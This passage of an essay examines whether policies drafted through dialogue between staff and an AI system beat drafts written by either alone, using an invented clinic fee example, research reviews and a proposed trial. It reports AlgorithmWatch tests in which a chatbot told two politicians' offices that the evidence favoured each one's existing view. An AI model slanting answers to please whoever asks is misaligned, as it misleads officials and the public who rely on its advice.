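Here *p* is the chance that the clause itself is faulty and *L* is the loss in each case. Suppose *p* is 5 per cent, *L* is £10, and a day's discussion has an even chance of finding a fault. The discussion is worth 25p if the clause will apply once and £2,500 if it will apply 10,000 times. A discussion that would take too long for one patient can therefore easily be worthwhile for a rule that covers all of them.

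Policies also serve conflicting goals. A clinic may want fewer empty appointments but also want poor patients to keep coming, and it cannot calculate how much of one to give up for the other. Often there is also no correct answer to check a policy against. A radiologist can find out later whether a shadow on a scan was a tumour, but a clinic that adopts one rule never sees what would have happened under another.

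### The argument, and an invented example

The case for writing policies through dialogue has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The people who run a policy or live under it know local facts that a system lacks, and the values at stake are theirs.
2. A system can recall more precedents than they can and test a draft on more cases.
3. Each side can point out what the other has left out.
4. A draft that both have revised several times should therefore be better than the draft either would have written alone.

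In this invented example, patients at a clinic miss about 100 appointments a month, and the staff ask a system to help them write a rule.

In the first round, the system proposes a £20 fee for every missed appointment and mentions other clinics that charge one. The staff reply by describing patients the fee would harm: a man who was in hospital on the day, a woman with dementia who forgot, a family whose letter went to an old address, and a carer who stayed at home because her mother had fallen.

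In the second round, the system drafts exemptions. The staff list 20 recent missed appointments and decide, before they see any results, that a charge would be fair in 11 and unfair in the other nine. The system then applies each version of the rule to all 20.

| Version of the rule | Fair charges (out of 11) | Unfair charges (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for everyone | 11 | 9 |
| Fee unless the patient sends proof of a good reason | 11 | 6 |
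| Fee unless the clinic's records show a good reason | 11 | 3 |
| The same, with the first missed appointment each year free | 5 | 1 |

In the third round, the staff drop the version that asks for proof, because the woman with dementia would never send any. The two remaining versions both rely on the clinic's records, but one also forgives a first offence. Forgiving it avoids two unfair charges but gives up six fair ones. The staff choose this version because they think one unfair charge is worse than letting three careless patients off.

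| Round | From the system | From the staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fee and the precedents for it | The patients it would harm |
| 2 | The exemptions and the test results | The 20 cases and the verdict on each |
| 3 | The number of charges each choice gives up | The judgement that sparing one patient an unfair charge matters more than three fair charges |

Neither side would have started with this rule. But 20 cases are few, and a rule adjusted to fit them may do worse on the next 20, so the staff should keep some cases back for a final test. The tables also don't show that, in three rounds, nobody asked whether a fee was the right idea or whether a text message two days before the appointment would do more good. Because the system opened by proposing a fee, the staff spent their effort on improving that proposal.

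### Local knowledge and wide recall

The claim about local facts is fairly safe. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, point out that whatever is missing from a model's training data will be largely missing from its output. Biancotti and Camassa (2023), in *Loquacity and Visible Emotion*, had ChatGPT write a policy brief for the board of the Bank of Italy. They found that naive use could produce superficial or irrelevant text and that the program needed a lot of expert supervision. Models have improved greatly since then, but even an excellent one can't account for a particular clinic posting its letters late unless someone supplies that fact.

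The claim about values is weaker. The staff in the example have their own values, and they will not pay the fee. A dialogue between a system and the people who draft a policy can exclude everyone else as thoroughly as a committee can.

AI can help policy staff get through more text. *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) compared a model-assisted analysis of public opinion with reports by policy analysts. The model-assisted analysis recovered many of the analysts' main themes faster, but making sense of them still took someone who knew the field. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes a randomised experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland in which staff who used AI to answer questions about documents scored 17 per cent higher and finished 34 per cent faster.

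AI can save less time than it first appears to. PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports but who won* (2025) describes a British government comparison of an AI-assisted evidence review with one that people did without AI. The AI-assisted review took 90.5 hours instead of 117.75. Scanning, analysis and synthesis took 40 fewer hours (49.5 instead of 89.5), but everything else took about 13 more (41 instead of about 28). A precedent from a language model also needs checking, because models sometimes invent sources.

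### Whether each side exposes the other's omissions

A system can help staff notice what they have overlooked only if its answers do not simply follow their views. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in April 2026, gives reasons to doubt that chatbots' answers are this independent. Its researchers tested prompts of the kind an official might write. In one test, a policy analyst needed replies to two German politicians' offices about the regulation of AI. The centre-left office favoured strong regulation, while the centre-right office worried about the burden on firms. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model drafted replies telling the first office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and the second that it favoured caution, with "medium" confidence each time.

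In another test, a model rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to a university economics institute, but at 0.58 when the prompt attributed the same argument to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model treated it as implausible that an opponent would make such an argument. Many people would instead give extra weight to an argument strong enough to convince an opponent.

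AlgorithmWatch describes these tests as small and says that similar changes of wording did not always have this effect, so the tests show that the effect can happen but not how often. The tests also included no human advisers for comparison, and civil servants can also learn what a minister likes to hear.

The group has two further objections. First, if many officials put similar questions to the same model, they will get similar answers. Their agreement will look like independent support when it is one opinion repeated, an error known as correlation neglect, here across a whole government. Second, official guidance tends to require a "human in the loop" without saying what that person should do, so someone who skims a draft and approves it has complied.

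Outsiders may not know that a conversation took place. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends an hour or two a day with a chatbot, usually going back and forth four or five times to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts under freedom of information rules, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

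Fourie and colleagues respond to such worries in general, though not to AlgorithmWatch specifically. They want policymakers to treat a model's output as unverified until someone has checked it against the original sources, to name a person responsible for each decision, and to disclose the model's role more fully the more it contributed to the substance. These measures address invented facts and secrecy, but do less about an answer that is slanted even though every sentence in it is true.

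Officials could also reply that safeguards slow down work that is already slow. AlgorithmWatch answers that such friction is an integral part of democracy. More practically, an extra day's work adds very little time per case when a rule will apply to thousands of people.

*Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* (Helming and Marsh), a set of guidelines from AlgorithmWatch, gives officials a structured dialogue to follow when they use chatbots, rather than asking them to stop. One person owns the work and another checks it. In the worked example, the owner lists the people affected and their interests before opening the chatbot, so that the checker can see what changed afterwards. The owner then keeps a short record of what they accepted, what they challenged and why. To detect sycophancy, they run a "swap test", asking the same question again on behalf of someone with different concerns.

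The clinic's staff could have asked their question again as if they were a patients' group. If the system had then proposed text messages instead of a fee, they would have learned that its first answer depended on who was asking. Writing down their aims beforehand might have had the same effect. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), an experiment on story writing, offers slight support for this. When writers merely confirmed what the AI had produced, readers rated the stories less interesting than those the same people had written without help (4.72 versus 4.96). There was no such drop for writers who still contributed to the ideas and the outline. Helming and Marsh illustrate their procedure with invented scenes and do not report a trial of it.

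People also need help noticing omissions. In *Beyond argumentation*, a study of 5,000 Americans, a chatbot prompted people to set out the arguments for their position on issues such as abortion and gun regulation. People with extreme views became more moderate. Their arguments did not get better, so the change apparently came from considering more alternatives. A policy writer needs roughly this kind of help from a conversation, although the study measured attitudes and did not ask anyone to write a rule.

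### Whether more revision means a better draft

Even if both sides find real omissions, the conclusion does not follow automatically, because revision can add faults too. A new exemption may open a loophole or contradict another clause. Suppose, with invented figures, that each round removes half of a draft's flaws and adds two new ones. A draft with 12 flaws has eight after one round, six after two and five after three, and it never gets below four. In general, if a round removes a fraction *r* of the flaws and adds *a* new ones, the number settles at

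*a* ÷ *r*

Revision greatly improves the system's first draft, which has 12 flaws, but it would make an experienced manager's draft with only three flaws worse. Dialogue improves on both first drafts only if *a* ÷ *r* is lower than the number of flaws in the better one and the two sides keep revising long enough to get below that number.

Testing a policy on listed cases should help, because it finds more of the old flaws and exposes new ones immediately. Some tools already build on this idea. In *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024), members of a group vote on how to handle concrete cases while they revise a policy. Their votes show whether they disagree about its wording or about what ought to happen. *PolicyPad* (2025) lets small groups of experts draft rules for a language model's behaviour and immediately see how the model responds in test scenarios.

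### The nearest evidence

Several projects have used AI to write policies or statements about policy, but they measured different things, and in most of them the system did not converse with the person making the decision.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a process that produced guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars. For each subject, 250 to 300 Americans read about the issue, wrote down their views and voted on one another's. Software picked out the views with support across age groups, parties and religions, and GPT-4 turned these into clauses. The organisers chose among the clauses, experts revised them, and a second group of citizens commented. About 1,000 more people then voted on the result. The process took two weeks and cost about $10,000 per subject.

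Support was 75 per cent for the medical guidelines, 78 per cent for those on vaccines and 81 per cent for those on wars. It was at least 70 per cent in every demographic group. These figures are high for divisive subjects, but people had no rival guidelines to compare, so the figures don't show how much the process contributed. The organisers had also built the guidelines from points on which people already agreed. A popular clause can still fail in practice, and Konya and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective way to evaluate quality.

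*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of the Habermas Machine, a system named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in Britain, in groups of about five, each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafted many possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and showed the group those with the best predicted support. The members ranked these, criticised the winner in private, and then ranked revised statements.

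In 75 of the groups, one participant, who had some training and the promise of a bonus, acted as mediator and also wrote a statement. Members preferred the system's statement 56 per cent of the time and the person's 44 per cent. The human mediators were not professionals and could not revise their statements after criticism, so the comparison was not between two complete dialogues.

Members preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64 to 68 per cent of choices, depending on the group of participants. They might have done so only because it came later and they had put work into it. To test this, the researchers ran another experiment, with 245 people, in which some of the revised statements came from a version of the system that had not seen the criticisms. People ranked the statements that took account of the criticisms higher, which is good evidence that the criticism itself helped,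 and not just the second attempt at drafting.

The system helped statements gain endorsement, but a statement may be acceptable to everybody because it is vague about who pays. The system also relayed views between citizens rather than arguing with a policymaker about a draft.

John Hollywood's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, describes an exercise with no outside participants. A language model wrote a strategy for reducing violent crime, then played the stakeholders, criticising the draft and suggesting changes. It kept the changes that improved the stakeholders' overall satisfaction and repeated the process. Hollywood judged the result much more detailed, and closer to the evidence, than what the model wrote when he simply asked for a strategy. He calls the work a "very small-scale pilot". If the result holds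 up, a system can gain from revision without a human partner, so a fair test has to compare dialogue with a system revising its own drafts.

In *Lessons from ‘Dragonfly Thinking’*, Anthea Roberts and Miranda Forsyth describe their work at the Australian National University with tools from a company that grew out of the university. These tools are much closer to the clinic example. A policymaker explains a problem, gets a first draft, and then questions and refines it as they might with a co-author. Roberts and Forsyth found that some users expected perfection and others distrusted the whole idea. But they give no data, and they raise but don't answer the question of whether people and AI achieve more together than either could alone.

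| Project | What it measured | Whom the system dealt with |
|---|---|---|
| Konya and colleagues | Public support | Citizens, whose views it turned into clauses |
| Tessler and colleagues | Preference for a statement, and agreement | Citizens, as their mediator |
| RAND | Quality, in the author's own judgement | Stakeholders that it simulated |
| Roberts and Forsyth | None of these | Policymakers, in conversation |

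Experiments on other workplace documents do measure quality. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) studied 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Working in pairs with access to Microsoft's Copilot, they had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the business. Half of the pairs worked however they liked, while the others had to discuss the plan on a call and then have Copilot draft it from the transcript. The pairs who had to follow this procedure finished far fewer plans, and the plans they finished scored lower.

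Technical trouble may explain much of that. Of the 165 people the researchers classified in the structured group, 77 could not connect with their partner and only 37 used Copilot jointly as intended. In a second task, people encouraged in training to treat Copilot as a "thought partner" and question it repeatedly wrote better documents than people with ordinary training, but the difference appeared only among the best documents. All the ordinary training sessions took place in the morning and all the others in the afternoon, so the time of day could have affected both results. The researchers work for Microsoft, and a language model graded the documents.

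In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), researchers wrote research proposals over two rounds with either an AI or another person. Human reviewers scored the proposals written with the AI 0.04 points higher on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.40. The AI may have been about as useful as a colleague, but the study doesn't show whether working with either was better than working alone, because it only compared the two kinds of partner.

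### A trial that would test the argument

No published trial appears to compare the quality of policies produced by people alone, a system alone, one-shot advice and dialogue. Safaei and Longo's *The End of the Policy Analyst?* comes closest. In it, retired senior public servants judged briefing notes written by a machine, by people, or by a machine and then edited by people. One of the two panels did not know that a machine was involved. The judges found that the tools of the time could not produce useful briefings alone. The experiment had no group in which person and machine could respond to each other. A newer trial of AI tools in policymaking, listed in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), mainly measures people's attitudes, reported practice and use of the platform.

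A decisive trial could use the clinic's problem. Researchers could randomly assign clinic managers to write a rule for missed appointments in one of three ways. Some would work alone, others would get one draft from the system that they could edit but not discuss, and the rest could exchange drafts and objections with it. In a fourth condition, the system would write rules without a manager, with as many rounds of revision as the dialogues had.

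Every manager would have two hours and the same word limit, because extra time or length could improve a score whatever the method. They would also have the same brief, stating the clinic's goals and how it weighs them against each other. Otherwise a persuasive system could change the managers' goals, and the researchers would have no common standard for comparing the rules.

Before anyone starts writing, a panel of staff and patients would decide what the clinic ought to do in each of 200 cases that the writers never see. There is no existing answer key, so the panel's decisions would serve as one, although they are only as good as the panel. Clerks who do not know how a rule was written would then apply it to the cases, and the main score would be the share of cases in which their result matches the panel's decision. If two clerks often reach different results with the same rule, its wording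 is unclear. Other raters, who also do not know how the rule was written, would look for omissions. The researchers would have to name the main score in advance, because one of half a dozen outcomes might well favour dialogue by chance.

For the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

16 ÷ *δ*²

rules, where *δ* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A difference of 0.3 would require roughly 180 rules per group, or about 540 managers and 1,080 hours of their time. Comparing dialogue with one-shot advice would show what the conversation adds. The harder comparison is with the system alone, since experiments on other tasks have usually found that the pair beats the person but not the better of the two.

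A fifth group, in which two managers discuss the rule with each other, would show whether the benefit comes from the system or from having someone to argue with. To test whether a high score means a better policy in practice, researchers would have to randomly assign the competing rules to clinics, then spend a year counting missed appointments, complaints and patients who stopped coming.
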